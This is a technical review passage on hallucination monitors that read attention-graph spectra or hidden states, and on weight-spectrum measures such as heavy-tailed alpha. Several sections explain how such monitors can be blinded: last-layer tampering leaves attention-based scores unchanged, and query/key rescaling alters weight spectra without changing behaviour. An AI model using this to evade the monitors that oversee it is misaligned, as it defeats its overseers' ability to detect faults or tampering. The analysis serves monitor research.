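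Evidence on sliding-window attention is thin. Noël's tests on Mistral-7B used proofs shorter than the model's window, so the window never cut off earlier tokens. When it does, later tokens can no longer attend to the start marker, which is usually the strongest attention sink. Conductance also falls as the text grows, which would worsen the effect of length. Dahlem and colleagues list sliding-window models as untested.

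They say the same of mixture-of-experts models, in which each token passes through only a few of many alternative feed-forward blocks. Noël did test one, Qwen-MoE-A2.7B, on the same proofs as the other models. On a balanced subset of 100 proofs, the largest effect size was 1.67, for spectral entropy at layer 14, with an accuracy of 83.0%. Noël compares this effect size with about 3.0 for ordinary models and attributes the difference to expert routing. But the figures for ordinary models come from the full set of 454 proofs, on which Qwen-MoE reached 2.73, within their range of 2.09 to 3.30. The comparison therefore gives little reason to attribute the lower effect size to the architecture.

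In the balanced subset, however, valid proofs had lower spectral entropy than invalid ones (2.17 against 2.52), whereas Noël describes higher entropy as typical of valid proofs in ordinary models. Noël suggests that the entropy reflects how focused the routing is. Testing that explanation would require recording which experts each token used, but the diagnostic uses only attention maps and hidden states. Dahlem and colleagues propose treating the assignment of tokens to experts as a second graph with its own conductance.

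None of these studies tests a hybrid model, which replaces some attention layers with recurrent or linear-attention layers. Those layers produce no softmax attention map, so LapEigvals, SinkProbe and the graph diagnostics would apply only to the remaining attention layers. Methods based on hidden-state covariance could still use every layer, but their thresholds would have to be recalibrated.

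## Different computations that give the same spectrum

Different computations often produce the same spectral summary, and a monitor that uses only the summary cannot tell them apart. Relabeling the tokens does not change the eigenvalues, and different graphs can have identical spectra. An attention map also omits the parts of the model that turn attention into an answer.

### Relabelling the tokens

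To renumber the tokens of an attention map A, we multiply it by a permutation matrix P, which has a single 1 in each row and column and zeros elsewhere. The product PAPᵀ is the same map with its rows and columns in the new order. Because PPᵀ = I and det P · det Pᵀ = 1,

det(PAPᵀ − λI) = det(P(A − λI)Pᵀ) = det(A − λI)

so both maps have the same eigenvalues. They also have the same singular values, since multiplying PAPᵀ by its own transpose gives PAAᵀPᵀ, a relabelled version of AAᵀ. This property is permutation invariance. It means that a spectrum cannot show which token received the attention. The symmetrised maps for Anna's and Ben's ages, for instance, are relabelled versions of each other apart from the self-loops, so their Laplacian eigenvalues do not show whether the head retrieved the right ages.

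The causal mask limits this result somewhat. Relabelling a raw causal map puts some attention above the diagonal, which the mask forbids, so two causal maps are never exact relabellings of each other. Their singular values and sink scores can therefore differ, and a trained probe could use those differences if they recurred across many texts. But these values don't identify tokens, so the probe would have to learn the connection from labelled examples.

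Practical detectors keep some labels. In LapEigvals and SinkProbe, every feature belongs to a known head and layer. This helps because heads specialise. For example, a change in a head that normally copies words from the prompt is informative even if the monitor cannot tell which words the head copied.

Averaging attention scores over heads discards which head has which score. If two heads have scores of −1 and −3, swapping the scores leaves the average unchanged. Averaging the attention maps themselves loses more information. If one head attends only to token a and another only to token b, their average map is the same as that of two heads that each divide attention equally between a and b.

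Frasca, Bar-Shalom and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Message-Passing on Attention Graphs for Hallucination Detection*, compared LLM-Check's averaged attention score with a logistic regression on the heads' separate scores. With Mistral-7B on questions about films, the AUROC at layer 32 rose from 0.615 to 0.730. On WinoBias, which tests for gender bias in deciding whom a pronoun refers to, it rose from 0.389 to 0.646 at layer 24. Most of the second gain may come from a change of sign, because reversing the sign of the averaged score would already give 0.611. A sign change can't explain the first gain, which may come from keeping the heads separate or from the weights the classifier learned for them.

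### Graphs with the same eigenvalues

Two graphs can be cospectral, meaning that their adjacency matrices have the same eigenvalues, even when one is not a relabelling of the other. *Which Graphs are Determined by their Spectrum?* (van Dam and Haemers, 2002) gives the smallest example. One graph is the star K₁,₄, in which a central node has an edge to each of four outer nodes. The other is a cycle of four nodes plus a fifth node with no edges. Both have the eigenvalues 2, 0, 0, 0 and −2.

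Two graphs have the same spectrum exactly when they have the same number of closed walks of every length. The star and the four-node cycle with an added isolated node both have 8 closed walks of two steps and 32 of four steps. In the star, 16 of the 32 begin at the centre and 4 at each outer node. In the other graph, 8 begin at each node of the cycle and none at the isolated node. The spectrum therefore doesn't distinguish a graph in which every node can reach a central hub from one in which no information can reach one of the nodes.

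The Laplacian distinguishes these two graphs, with eigenvalues of 0, 1, 1, 1 and 5 for the star and 0, 0, 2, 2 and 4 for the other graph. The Laplacian spectrum always determines the number of components and the number of spanning trees, which are the ways of connecting all the nodes with as few edges as possible.

However, the Laplacian has cospectral pairs of its own. One of van Dam and Haemers's examples has 15 nodes:

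- a group of five nodes that all have edges to one another, plus five separate pairs
- the Petersen graph, a connected network of ten nodes with three neighbours each, plus five isolated nodes

Both graphs have Laplacian eigenvalues of 0 (six times), 2 (five times) and 5 (four times).

The two graphs still have the same spectrum when an attention sink is added. Suppose each edge is an attention weight of 0.2 from a later token to an earlier one, each of the 15 tokens also attends to a start marker with weight 0.1, and the remaining weight goes to the token itself. After symmetrisation, both graphs are connected and have the eigenvalues 0, 0.05 (five times), 0.25 (five times), 0.55 (four times) and 0.80. Any function of these eigenvalues is therefore the same for both graphs, including the Fiedler value of 0.05 and Khazem's free energy. Real attention maps can only approximate this pair, because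 softmax gives every allowed token some weight.

A monitor that used the raw eigenvalues together with the Laplacian eigenvalues would separate the two graphs. The raw eigenvalues are the tokens' self-attention weights. In the group of five, the last token gives 0.2 to each of the other four and 0.1 to the start marker, which leaves a self-attention weight of 0.1. In the Petersen graph, no token attends to more than three others in the network, so every self-attention weight is at least 0.3.

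Cospectral graphs are fairly common among small unweighted graphs. van Dam and Haemers report enumerations of every graph with up to 11 nodes, about a billion of them at the largest size:

| Nodes | Share not determined by adjacency eigenvalues | Share not determined by Laplacian eigenvalues |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 10.5% | 12.5% |
| 9 | 18.6% | 15.5% |
| 10 | 21.3% | 11.8% |
| 11 | 21.1% | 7.9% |

Some mathematicians suspect that the spectrum determines almost every large graph, but this conjecture is far from proven. Koval and Kwan (2024), in *Exponentially Many Graphs Are Determined by Their Spectrum*, took a step towards it by proving that the number of graphs determined by their spectrum grows at least exponentially with the number of vertices.

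Almost every large tree (a connected graph without cycles) has the same adjacency spectrum as some other tree, and the same holds for the Laplacian spectrum. A head in which each token attends to just one earlier token produces a tree, so very selective attention is close to the worst case for identifying the attention graph from its spectrum.

Even if true, the conjecture would be of little use to a monitor, because it concerns graphs whose edges are either present or absent. Attention weights vary continuously, and there are far more of them than eigenvalues, so several weights can change together while the eigenvalues stay fixed. In the three-token example, "cat" gives 0.75 of its attention to "The", and "slept" gives 0.60 to "The" and 0.30 to "cat". If "cat" instead gives 0.814 to "The", and "slept" gives 0.436 to "The" and 0.400 to "cat", the Laplacian eigenvalues are still 0, 0.63 and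 1.02, even though "slept" now divides its attention almost equally between the two words. The two cases are connected by a curve of attention maps that all have these eigenvalues, and only a few maps on the curve are relabellings of one another.

### The Weisfeiler-Leman test

Graph theorists often measure how well a summary distinguishes graphs by comparing it with the Weisfeiler-Leman test. The basic version, 1-WL, starts with every node the same colour. In each round, a node's new colour depends on its old colour and on how many neighbours it has of each colour. If two graphs end with different numbers of nodes of some colour, they are certainly different. If the numbers agree, the test is inconclusive.

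The star and the four-cycle plus a node get different colours after one round, because their nodes have different numbers of neighbours. The test fails on two separate triangles and a cycle of six nodes. Every node in both graphs has two neighbours, so all of them have the same colour forever. The eigenvalues do separate these two:

| | Adjacency eigenvalues | Laplacian eigenvalues |
|---|---|---|
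| **Two triangles** | 2, 2, −1, −1, −1, −1 | 0, 0, 3, 3, 3, 3 |
| **Six-node cycle** | 2, 1, 1, −1, −1, −2 | 0, 1, 1, 3, 3, 4 |

Neither the 1-WL test nor the adjacency spectrum is stronger than the other. *Homomorphism Expressivity of Spectral Invariant Graph Neural Networks* (Gai, Du and colleagues, 2025) explains the difference using homomorphisms, which map a small pattern into a graph so that edges land on edges. The 1-WL test is equivalent to counting homomorphisms from every tree, while the adjacency spectrum is equivalent to counting them from every cycle, apart from two trivial patterns. A homomorphism from a cycle of k nodes is a closed walk of k steps, so the result for the spectrum agrees with van Dam and Haemers's criterion.

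Eigenvectors can add much of the missing information, but their signs are arbitrary, and so is the choice of eigenvectors when an eigenvalue repeats. Projection matrices avoid this problem. The projection matrix for an eigenvalue is the sum of vvᵀ over any full set of perpendicular unit eigenvectors v for that eigenvalue, and every such set gives the same matrix. Its entry for nodes i and j describes how they are related at that frequency. Zhang, Zhao and Maron (2024), in *On the Expressive Power of Spectral Invariant Graph Neural Networks*, use these entries as edge labels in a colouring procedure like 1-WL. They prove that this procedure is strictly weaker than 3-WL, a more powerful test based on larger groups of nodes. Gai and colleagues prove that it is strictly stronger than 1-WL, and that each additional round of colouring lets it separate more graphs.

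These comparisons assume unlabelled nodes and unweighted edges. An attention map has labelled nodes and weighted edges, so even a simple colouring procedure preserves all of its information. The first round colours each token by the list of weights it gives to earlier tokens. Token i has i − 1 such weights, so every token gets a different colour. The second round records how much weight each token gives to each earlier colour, so the colours together contain the entire attention map. For n tokens, the spectrum contains only n eigenvalues. The limits above therefore come from reducing the map to its spectrum, and a detector that works on the graph directly can avoid them.

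### What an attention map leaves out

A complete set of attention maps describes only part of the model's computation. Dahlem and colleagues note that a head's attention operator depends on the queries, keys and mask but not on the values. The operator also omits the output projection, which writes the head's result into the hidden states, and the feed-forward block, which then transforms each token's state separately.

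In the last layer, the values and the output projection act after the model has computed its final attention map. Changing them can change the answer, but every attention map on that forward pass stays the same. Suppose a last-layer head gives 0.8 of its attention to one earlier token and 0.2 to another. For each unit of attention, the first token adds 2 to the score of "yes" relative to "no", and the second subtracts 1. The head therefore contributes 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 1 = 1.4. If nothing else favours either answer, the probability of "yes" is 80%. Reversing the sign of the output projection changes the contribution to −1.4 and the probability to 20%. A monitor that reads only attention maps could not detect this change before the model writes its answer.

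The two models may become distinguishable if the answer continues, because each model's input then includes its own earlier words, and the different texts produce different attention maps. In forced-scoring tests like those of Dahlem and colleagues, however, both models process the same finished text, so their attention maps agree for its whole length even if the models would have generated opposite answers.

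The argument is weaker for earlier layers. A change to the values in layer 5 alters the hidden states that enter layer 6, and usually the queries and keys computed from them. The argument also does not apply to a monitor that reads the output of the last layer, though such a monitor would still miss a change in the final step that converts hidden states into word probabilities. The practical danger is that fine-tuning or tampering could affect only the end of the model, and an attention-based monitor calibrated before the change would still give the same texts the same scores.

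An older debate about attention concerned the opposite case. In *Attention is not Explanation* (2019), Jain and Wallace showed that replacing a recurrent text classifier's attention weights with very different ones often gave nearly the same prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019) that the existence of alternative weights does not make the learned ones meaningless, because a model learns its attention together with its other parts. Both papers were about whether attention weights explain a prediction, while a monitor needs only a statistical difference between faulty and sound cases. But if either the attention or the answer can change without the other, that difference has to be established empirically for each model and task.

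### A limit on every monitor that uses the summary

The harm these coincidences can do to monitoring has an exact upper bound. Let δ be the total variation distance between the summary's distribution in faulty computations and its distribution in sound ones. This is the largest amount by which any set of summary values is more probable in faulty computations than in sound ones. It is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap.

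A monitor raises an alarm for some set of summary values. Its recall is the probability of that set in faulty cases, and its false-alarm rate is the probability in sound cases. By the definition of δ,

recall − false-alarm rate ≤ δ

for every possible monitor, whatever its design or training data. At a false-alarm rate of x, recall is therefore at most x + δ, and never more than 1. The AUROC is the average recall over all false-alarm rates from 0 to 1, so

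AUROC ≤ ∫₀¹ min(1, x + δ) dx = ½ + δ − δ²/2

Suppose that in 40% of wrong answers, the fault has no effect on the distribution of the summary. Then δ is at most 0.6. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, recall cannot exceed 61%, and the AUROC cannot exceed 0.5 + 0.6 − 0.18 = 0.92. In this case the AUROC is in fact at most 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 1 = 0.80, because wrong answers whose faults don't affect the summary rank above correct answers only half the time. The general bound is higher because it also allows for correct answers with summary values that never occur in wrong answers. A monitor can reach that bound if a share δ of correct answers have such values and a share δ of wrong answers have values that never occur in correct answers.

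The bound also gives a minimum δ for any measured AUROC. LapEigvals' AUROC of 0.889 on TriviaQA implies that δ was at least 0.53 there. Part of δ can come from differences in length or subject between right and wrong answers, so a large δ on a benchmark does not guarantee a large δ in deployment.

Compressing the summary further cannot increase δ, because any set of values of the shorter summary corresponds to a set of values of the longer one. The limit for the entire attention map is therefore at least as high as the limit for its eigenvalues, and adding the hidden states to the map cannot lower it. Whether a detector gets closer to the higher limit depends on its design and the number of labelled examples. The limit is also hard to measure, because a trained detector's results give only a lower bound on δ. A weak result may reflect a poor detector rather than an uninformative summary.

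### Separating the prompt from the response

*Hallucination Detection in LLMs with Topological Divergence on Attention Graphs* (Bazarova, Volodichev and colleagues, 2025) presents TOHA, a detector for models that answer from a supplied document. TOHA keeps one label that eigenvalues discard, which is whether a token belongs to the prompt or the response. It turns each attention weight w into a distance of 1 − w and sets all distances within the prompt to zero, which in effect merges the prompt into one node. It then finds the set of edges with the smallest total length that connects every response token to the prompt, directly or through other response tokens. The score is this total length divided by the number of response tokens.

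In a two-token response, the first token might give 0.8 of its attention to a prompt token, while the second gives 0.7 to the first and at most 0.4 to any prompt token. Each connection's length is one minus its attention, so the shortest connections have lengths of 0.2 and 0.3, and the score is their average, 0.25. If the most that either token gives to any prompt token is 0.1, the lengths are 0.9 and 0.3 and the score is 0.60. A high score means the response is weakly linked to the document.

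TOHA averages this score over at most ten heads, which it selects with a small labelled set. To test the value of the partition, Bazarova and colleagues compared it with the same procedure on the whole graph, where connections within the prompt also count. The published labels of the two models appear to be swapped, so the table assigns the results to the models whose main results they match:

| Model and dataset | AUROC, whole graph | AUROC, prompt merged |
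|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, CoQA | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| Llama-2-7B, MS MARCO | 0.38 | 0.65 |
| Mistral-7B, CoQA | 0.60 | 0.89 |
| Mistral-7B, MS MARCO | 0.37 | 0.76 |

The gains on CoQA are large, but those on MS MARCO, a set of questions with long answers, are harder to interpret. The procedure selects heads whose scores were higher for hallucinated answers in the labelled set, so results well below 0.5 on new answers are surprising.

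In another test, they trained classifiers on one feature from every head. With Mistral-7B, the largest singular value gave an AUROC of 0.73 on MS MARCO and 0.72 on CoQA, while the TOHA score gave 0.86 and 0.98. But TOHA's advantage nearly disappeared in Binkowski and colleagues' comparison for SinkProbe, which used the same type of classifier for all features. Averaged over their 28 combinations of model and dataset, the AUROC was 0.812 for the TOHA features and 0.805 for LapEigvals. Many of those questions come without a document, which puts TOHA at a disadvantage, but its average lead was also only about 0.005 on the reading-comprehension questions of SQuADv2.

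Some of the heads that TOHA selects are copying heads, which attend to whatever followed earlier occurrences of the current text. Using only the four strongest copying heads and no hallucination labels, Bazarova and colleagues got an AUROC on CoQA of 0.89 for Llama-2-7B and 0.77 for Mistral-7B. When there is nothing to copy, a copying head tends to attend to the start marker, and they observed this more often in hallucinated answers. But if the start marker counts as part of the prompt, strong attention to it lowers the score. Hallucinations could then have higher scores, as they found, only if this attention were weaker than the attention to copied words in sound answers.

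TOHA still cannot tell prompt tokens apart. If the prompt contains Anna's and Ben's ages, and each of the two later tokens gives 0.6 of its attention to one of them, each token's distance from the prompt is 0.4 whether that age is the right one or the wrong one. TOHA can detect that an answer lacks support in the document, but it is not suited to detecting that the model read the wrong line.

### Learning on the attention graph

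Graph neural networks can use the whole attention graph. In CHARM, a detector by Frasca and colleagues, each node holds a token's attention weights to itself, and each edge holds the attention weights between two tokens, in both cases from all heads and layers. At each step, CHARM updates every token's features using messages from the tokens that token attends to. It then averages the features over the tokens and classifies the response. Frasca and colleagues prove that a single step is enough to approximate LLM-Check's attention score and Lookback Lens as closely as desired.

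They compared the detectors on Mistral-7B's answers to the film questions, WinoBias and a set of mathematical problems. CHARM's figures are averages over three training runs:

| Detector | Films | WinoBias | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| LapEigvals | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.736 |
| Fixed averaging of neighbours' self-attention | 0.786 | 0.638 | 0.774 |
| CHARM, attention only | 0.803 | 0.704 | 0.765 |
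| Probe on hidden states, layer 24 | 0.770 | 0.766 | 0.777 |
| CHARM, attention and hidden states | 0.797 | 0.778 | 0.808 |

Using the full graph improved on LapEigvals by 0.074 for films and 0.029 for mathematics but was worse by 0.037 on WinoBias, so a higher theoretical limit doesn't ensure a better detector. A fixed average over neighbouring tokens reached 0.786 on films, so much of the gain there didn't need learned messages. Adding the hidden states raised CHARM's AUROC on WinoBias from 0.704 to 0.778, which fits the argument that attention maps omit relevant information, but a simple probe on the hidden states had already reached 0.766.

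To measure how much the graph contributed, Frasca and colleagues removed the edges and trained the same kind of network on the token features alone. The AUROC for identifying hallucinated tokens in news summaries written by Llama-2-7B fell from 0.754 to 0.708. On mathematics, with hidden states included, the AUROC fell only from 0.817 to 0.806.

The CHARM detector does not need most of the small attention weights. On answers to questions about documents, it performed about as well with 7,459 edges per text as with 197,785, and only slightly worse with the 1,119 strongest. But it does need the weights between particular tokens, and a list of eigenvalues does not preserve them.

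*CausalGaze* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) also combines hidden states and attention in a graph network, and adds a step that adjusts the edges according to how strongly they affect the detector's loss. With Llama-2-7B on TruthfulQA, it reached an AUROC of 0.881, compared with 0.616 for LLM-Check and 0.782 for a classifier on hidden states. An earlier graph network without the adjustment reached 0.880. Kong and colleagues describe the adjustment as a causal intervention, but it changes the graph used by the detector, not the attention inside the language model. It can therefore identify edges that matter to the detector, but cannot show that they caused the hallucination.

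Keeping more of the map has not solved the problem of transfer between tasks. On the news summaries, CHARM had an AUROC of 0.754 when trained on similar summaries but 0.641 when trained on the document questions. Lookback Lens, which uses much simpler features, had 0.686 when it was also trained on the questions. When both were trained on summaries and tested on the questions, CHARM did better than Lookback Lens, with 0.655 against 0.620, but worse than the 0.748 it had when trained on the questions.

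## What the spectra of weight matrices show

Weight matrices stay fixed after training, so a score based only on their spectra is the same for every answer and distinguishes true answers from false ones with an AUROC of exactly 0.5. Weight spectra can still help to compare models, find badly trained layers or detect tampering, such as a planted backdoor. These uses need care, because the individual matrices can change a great deal without changing the model's outputs.

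### The random baseline and alpha

Let W be a weight matrix with N rows and M columns, where N is at least M. Researchers usually study the eigenvalues of X = WᵀW/N, which are the squared singular values of W divided by N. Before training, the entries of W are typically independent random numbers with mean 0 and some variance σ². For a large matrix of this kind, the Marchenko–Pastur law gives the whole spectrum. The eigenvalues fill the range

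σ²(1 − √(M/N))² ≤ λ ≤ σ²(1 + √(M/N))²

and stop sharply at both ends. With σ = 1, the range is 0 to 4 for a square matrix and 0.25 to 2.25 for one with four times as many rows as columns.

An eigenvalue well above the upper edge is unlikely to come from random entries, so it probably reflects something the layer learned. *Random matrix analysis of deep neural network weight matrices* (2022) reports that in the second hidden layer of a small trained network, most singular values still followed a slightly modified Marchenko–Pastur distribution, but a few were too large to be explained by randomness.

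In many larger models the upper end has no sharp edge. The density of eigenvalues falls off roughly as λ^−α instead, and a smaller α means a heavier tail. WeightWatcher, an open-source tool, fits this exponent by trying different starting points λ_min for the tail. For each one, it takes the k eigenvalues above λ_min and computes

α = 1 + k / Σ ln(λ_i/λ_min)

It then keeps the starting point whose fitted curve is closest to the data. If λ_min is 1, eigenvalues of 8, 4 and 2 give α = 1.72, and eigenvalues of 2, 1.5 and 1.2 give α = 3.34. The Hill estimator, a common alternative, uses the same formula but fixes k in advance.

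Multiplying every weight by ten does not change α, because the fit uses only the ratios between eigenvalues. But α depends heavily on where the fit starts. *SETOL* shows a layer of the image model VGG19 where two starting points fit almost equally well but give different values of α.

### Heavy-tailed self-regularisation

The idea that these tails measure the quality of training comes from Martin and Mahoney (2018), in *Implicit Self-Regularization in Deep Neural Networks*. Regularisation means any restraint that keeps a model from fitting the accidents of its training data. They argued that training supplies such a restraint by itself and that the spectrum records how much. Their scheme has five phases and a pathological sixth:

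| Phase | Spectrum |
|---|---|
| Random-like | Marchenko–Pastur |
| Bleeding-out | A few eigenvalues just past the edge |
| Bulk and spikes | Separate large eigenvalues |
| Bulk-decay | The edge blurs into a tail |
| Heavy-tailed | A power law with no clear edge |
| Rank collapse | One or a few eigenvalues dominate |

Martin and Mahoney found that the weight spectra of LeNet5, an early image model, had a random bulk with spikes, while those of AlexNet, Inception and nearly every other large model they examined had heavy tails. To show that training settings can cause this difference, they trained a miniature AlexNet repeatedly, reducing the batch size (the number of examples per update) from 500 to 2. As the batch size fell, the spectra of the fully connected layers changed continuously from random-like to heavy-tailed, and accuracy on new data rose.

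This suggested that one could judge a model without any test data. Later work averaged α over a model's layers, or used a version that includes the largest eigenvalue, α̂ = α log₁₀ λ_max. According to *SETOL*, these averages tracked the reported accuracy of hundreds of public image and language models, and better models generally had lower α. *SETOL* also reports that 80% to 90% of layers in large, well-trained models have an α between 2 and 6, and that for transformers, the quality of the power-law fit often predicts model quality better than α does.

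The combined measure α̂ is fragile because it depends on the matrix's scale. If two layers have α of 2 and 4 and both have a largest eigenvalue of 10, their α̂ values are 2 and 4. If a different normalisation makes that eigenvalue 0.1, the values become −2 and −4, and the order reverses. *SETOL* suggests that this explains why an earlier study found that α̂ falls as quality improves, while the newer theory predicts that it rises, but acknowledges that nobody has checked this rigorously.

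### A theory of alpha equal to 2

*SETOL* tries to derive these measures from statistical physics. It treats the trained layer as a teacher and averages over all the "student" matrices that resemble it. This gives an estimate, based only on the layer's eigenvalues, of how much the layer contributes to accuracy on new data. The theory is semi-empirical because those eigenvalues are measured.

The derivation yields a second criterion for an ideally trained layer, independent of the power-law fit. To apply it, one rescales the eigenvalues so that their average is 1, then multiplies them from the largest down until the product falls to 1. For a layer with eigenvalues 4, 1.25, 0.5, 0.4, 0.35, 0.3 and 0.2, the first four have a product of 1. The theory predicts that this group contains the layer's useful knowledge and that, in an ideal layer, it coincides with the power-law tail, at an α of about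 2.

Martin and Hinrichs tested this on a network with two hidden layers that classifies handwritten digits, using five random seeds per setting. They raised the learning rate in steps from the default to 32 times the default. As it rose to 16 times the default, α in the larger hidden layer fell towards 2 and test error also fell. At 32 times, α dropped below 2 and both training and test error increased sharply. Keeping only the group of eigenvalues whose product is 1 left test error almost unchanged. The two ways of choosing the tail agreed more closely as α approached 2.

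These results fit the theory, but the learning rate changed both α and the error, so they do not show that α controls the error. Only one step of the experiment crossed α = 2. Reducing the batch size to 1 gave the same pattern, but this is not independent confirmation because a smaller batch affects training in nearly the same way as a higher learning rate.

The explanation of why α = 2 is special has also changed. *SETOL* states that a power law has infinite variance when α is below 2, but the variance of a density proportional to λ^−α is already infinite at α = 3, and the mean becomes infinite at α = 2. Martin (2026), in *A Spectral Renormalization-Group View of Learning*, instead argues from scale. The sum of the eigenvalues in a range is proportional to the integral of λ × λ^−α over that range. At α = 2, the eigenvalues between 1 and 10 have the same sum as those between 10 and 100, and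 so on for every further factor of ten. At α = 3, each range contributes a tenth as much as the previous one, and at α = 1.5 about three times as much, so the largest eigenvalues dominate the total. Martin describes the claim that good layers have α near 2 as empirical, and the warning bands on his plots of OpenAI's GPT-OSS models as heuristic.

### Where alpha fails

The most direct challenge is *Why Heavy-Tailed Weight Spectra Predict Model Quality* (2026), which repeated the comparison of image models with the weights that the torchvision library offered in May 2026. The heavy-tail measures no longer predicted quality across types of model, or within the ResNet family, where they had originally succeeded. The exponent α alone was a poor predictor on the older weights too. The study's own measure, based on free energy, correlated strongly with quality on the new weights, but on the older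 ones the correlation was positive for some groups of models and negative for others. None of these measures seems safe to apply to models trained in a new way.

*Spectral Signatures of Data Quality* (2026) used the tail exponent α of one layer to predict what share of the training labels had been deliberately corrupted. The predictions had an R² of 0.984, with each tested model left out of the fit. When the labels stayed the same and the training settings varied instead, α did not predict performance. A change in α can therefore be good evidence of bad data if everything else is equal, but that is almost never true of models from different developers.

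An α near 2 does not guarantee a good model either. *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (2026) studies networks that learn to generalise and then lose the ability when training continues for a very long time. It reports poor generalisation with α near or below 2, and notes that some very well-trained models have layers with α far above 2. Researchers also disagree on the healthy range. *Predicting Privacy Leakage from Weight Spectral Density* (2026) counts a layer as well regularised between 2 and 4 and as undertrained above 4, so a layer with an α of 5 would count as undertrained there but fall within *SETOL*'s limits.

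*SETOL*'s comparison of two language models shows how easy it is to read too much into the exponents. Every layer of Falcon-40B had an exponent between 2 and 6, while many layers of Llama-65B were above 6 and a few were below 2. *SETOL* interprets this as a sign that some Llama layers had learned too little and others had overfitted to compensate, which hurt performance. But the evidence for this compensation comes from a small digit classifier rather than from these language models.

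### The shape of the matrix

Part of the variation in α comes from the dimensions of the matrix, not from training. *Eigenspectrum Analysis of Neural Networks without Aspect Ratio Bias* (Hu, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the last layer of the image model ResNet-18, which has 512 rows and 100 columns. By the Marchenko–Pastur law, a random matrix of this shape with σ = 1 has eigenvalues between 0.31 and 2.08, while a square one has them between 0 and 4. The narrower range makes the tail look lighter, so α comes out too high and a well-trained layer looks undertrained.

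Their correction, FARMS, slides a window of fixed shape over every weight matrix, pools the eigenvalues of the resulting submatrices and fits α to the pool. Square windows worked best in their tests. They tested whether the corrected values are more useful for pruning, which deletes some of a model's weights to make it smaller. They used the rule introduced in *AlphaPruning* (2024), which deletes more weights from layers with lighter tails, and changed only how α is measured.

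The table gives results for LLaMA-7B, with SparseGPT choosing the individual weights to delete. Lower perplexity is better, and the accuracy is an average over seven question-answering and reasoning tasks.

| Share of weights deleted | Perplexity, original α | Perplexity, FARMS | Accuracy, original α | Accuracy, FARMS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 18.66 | 18.53 | 44.79% | 44.84% |
| 75% | 36.52 | 35.47 | 40.89% | 40.93% |
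| 80% | 96.02 | 79.42 | 36.63% | 37.50% |
| 85% | 272.84 | 234.46 | 34.86% | 35.25% |

The headline improvement of 17.3% is in perplexity at 80% sparsity. At that level, the pruned model's average accuracy on the seven tasks is hardly better than chance with either version of α. Chance is about 35.7%, because three of the tasks offer two choices and the other four normally offer four. At 70% sparsity, where the model retains more of its ability, the correction makes almost no difference. The result at 80% also depends on the window. Across 16 combinations of window size and number of windows, perplexity ranged from 79.42 to 99.23. The headline figure comes from the best combination, though 14 of the 16 beat the original method.

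Training methods use α similarly. TempBalance, an earlier method, gives higher learning rates to layers with lighter tails, assuming they have more to learn. Using FARMS to calculate α raised its test accuracy on a 100-category image dataset from 79.03% to 79.35% for ResNet-18 and from 73.89% to 74.03% for VGG19. These gains are small, but TempBalance normally also has to exempt layers with extreme shapes, and FARMS removes that need. Without FARMS, dropping the exemption reduced accuracy on VGG19 from 74.19% to 73.22%. With FARMS, accuracy stayed stable or improved when Hu and colleagues included every layer.

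*One LR Doesn't Fit All* (2026) uses α to set each layer's learning rate during language model pretraining, and *AlphaDecay* (2025) uses it to set each layer's weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at every step. The *Bielik 11B v2 Technical Report* (2025) describes how the developers of a Polish language model used WeightWatcher to look for overtrained and undertrained layers in successive versions.

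*AlphaDecay* is based on the observation that query and key matrices in Llama-2-13B have heavier tails than feed-forward matrices. Shape may explain some of this, since the query and key matrices are square and the feed-forward ones are not. But it cannot explain all of it, because *Small Singular Values Matter* (2024) found that in three families of language models, query matrices also deviate more from the Marchenko–Pastur law than attention-output matrices do.

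### Rival explanations of heavy tails

Several mechanisms besides good learning can produce heavy tails, which makes α harder to interpret. *Multiplicative noise and heavy tails in stochastic optimization* (2020) shows that the randomness of training on small batches can make individual weights heavy-tailed over time, because the noise in each update grows with the weights. The paper leaves open whether the eigenvalues also become heavy-tailed. This mechanism fits poorly with the large models that *SETOL* describes, whose spectra are heavy-tailed but whose individual weights are not.

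Heavy tails can also form without noise from sampling the training data. *Dimension-Corrected Hitting Times for Heavy-Tailed Spectral Emergence in Neural Optimizer Dynamics* (2026) discusses experiments in which a small network learns to imitate another and every update uses all of the data. A few large steps push one eigenvalue out of the bulk, and a heavy tail can form later. One run may reach a heavy tail at step 5 and another at step 190, yet both can end with similar exponents, so a monitor cannot infer the path of training from the final α.

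Networks can also learn without developing a heavy tail. By changing the training procedure, *Spectral Evolution and Invariance in Linear-width Neural Networks* (2022) obtained an unchanged bulk, a bulk with one spike, or a heavy tail. The heavy-tailed networks generalised best in those experiments. *Decomposing SGD Dynamics in Neural Networks* (2026) derives the bulk with spikes for networks that learn from a simple teacher. Hodgkinson, Wang and Mahoney (2025), in *Models of Heavy-Tailed Mechanistic Universality*, propose a family of random matrices that covers both random-like and heavy-tailed spectra, and use it to study which properties of a network lead to heavy tails.

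### Different weights, same function

A more basic problem is that a model's behaviour does not determine the spectra of its individual matrices. Write each token's hidden state as a row x_i. Its query is x_iW_Q and its key is x_iW_K, so the attention score between tokens i and j, before division by √d, is

x_i W_Q W_Kᵀ x_jᵀ

Now choose any invertible d × d matrix R. Replace W_Q by W_QR, and W_K by W_K(R⁻¹)ᵀ. The new product is

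W_Q R R⁻¹ W_Kᵀ = W_Q W_Kᵀ

so every score, and with it every output of the model, stays the same. *Your Query Is My Key* (2026) expresses this by noting that the training loss depends on the two matrices only through their product.

If R is a rotation, the singular values of each matrix also stay the same. If it stretches some directions more than others, they change. Suppose that a head has d = 2 and that W_Q and W_K are diagonal:

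| Version | Singular values of W_Q | Singular values of W_K | Singular values of W_QW_Kᵀ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4, 1 | 1, 1 | 4, 1 |
| R = diag(½, 2) | 2, 2 | 2, 0.5 | 4, 1 |
| R = diag(½, 1) | 2, 1 | 2, 1 | 4, 1 |

All three versions give the same answers to every prompt. If the columns of W_Q are linearly independent, one can choose R to give W_Q any list of positive singular values. One could therefore move a heavy tail from the queries to the keys, or give the queries a tail with an α of exactly 2.

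Rescaling is enough to do this in practice, because software usually stores the query weights of all heads in a layer as one large matrix. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) describes multiplying one head's query weights by a constant c and dividing its key weights by c. A single head's α would not change, since α ignores overall scale. But in a layer of 32 heads, setting c to 10 makes one head's query weights ten times larger relative to those of the other 31, which changes the spectrum of the combined matrix.

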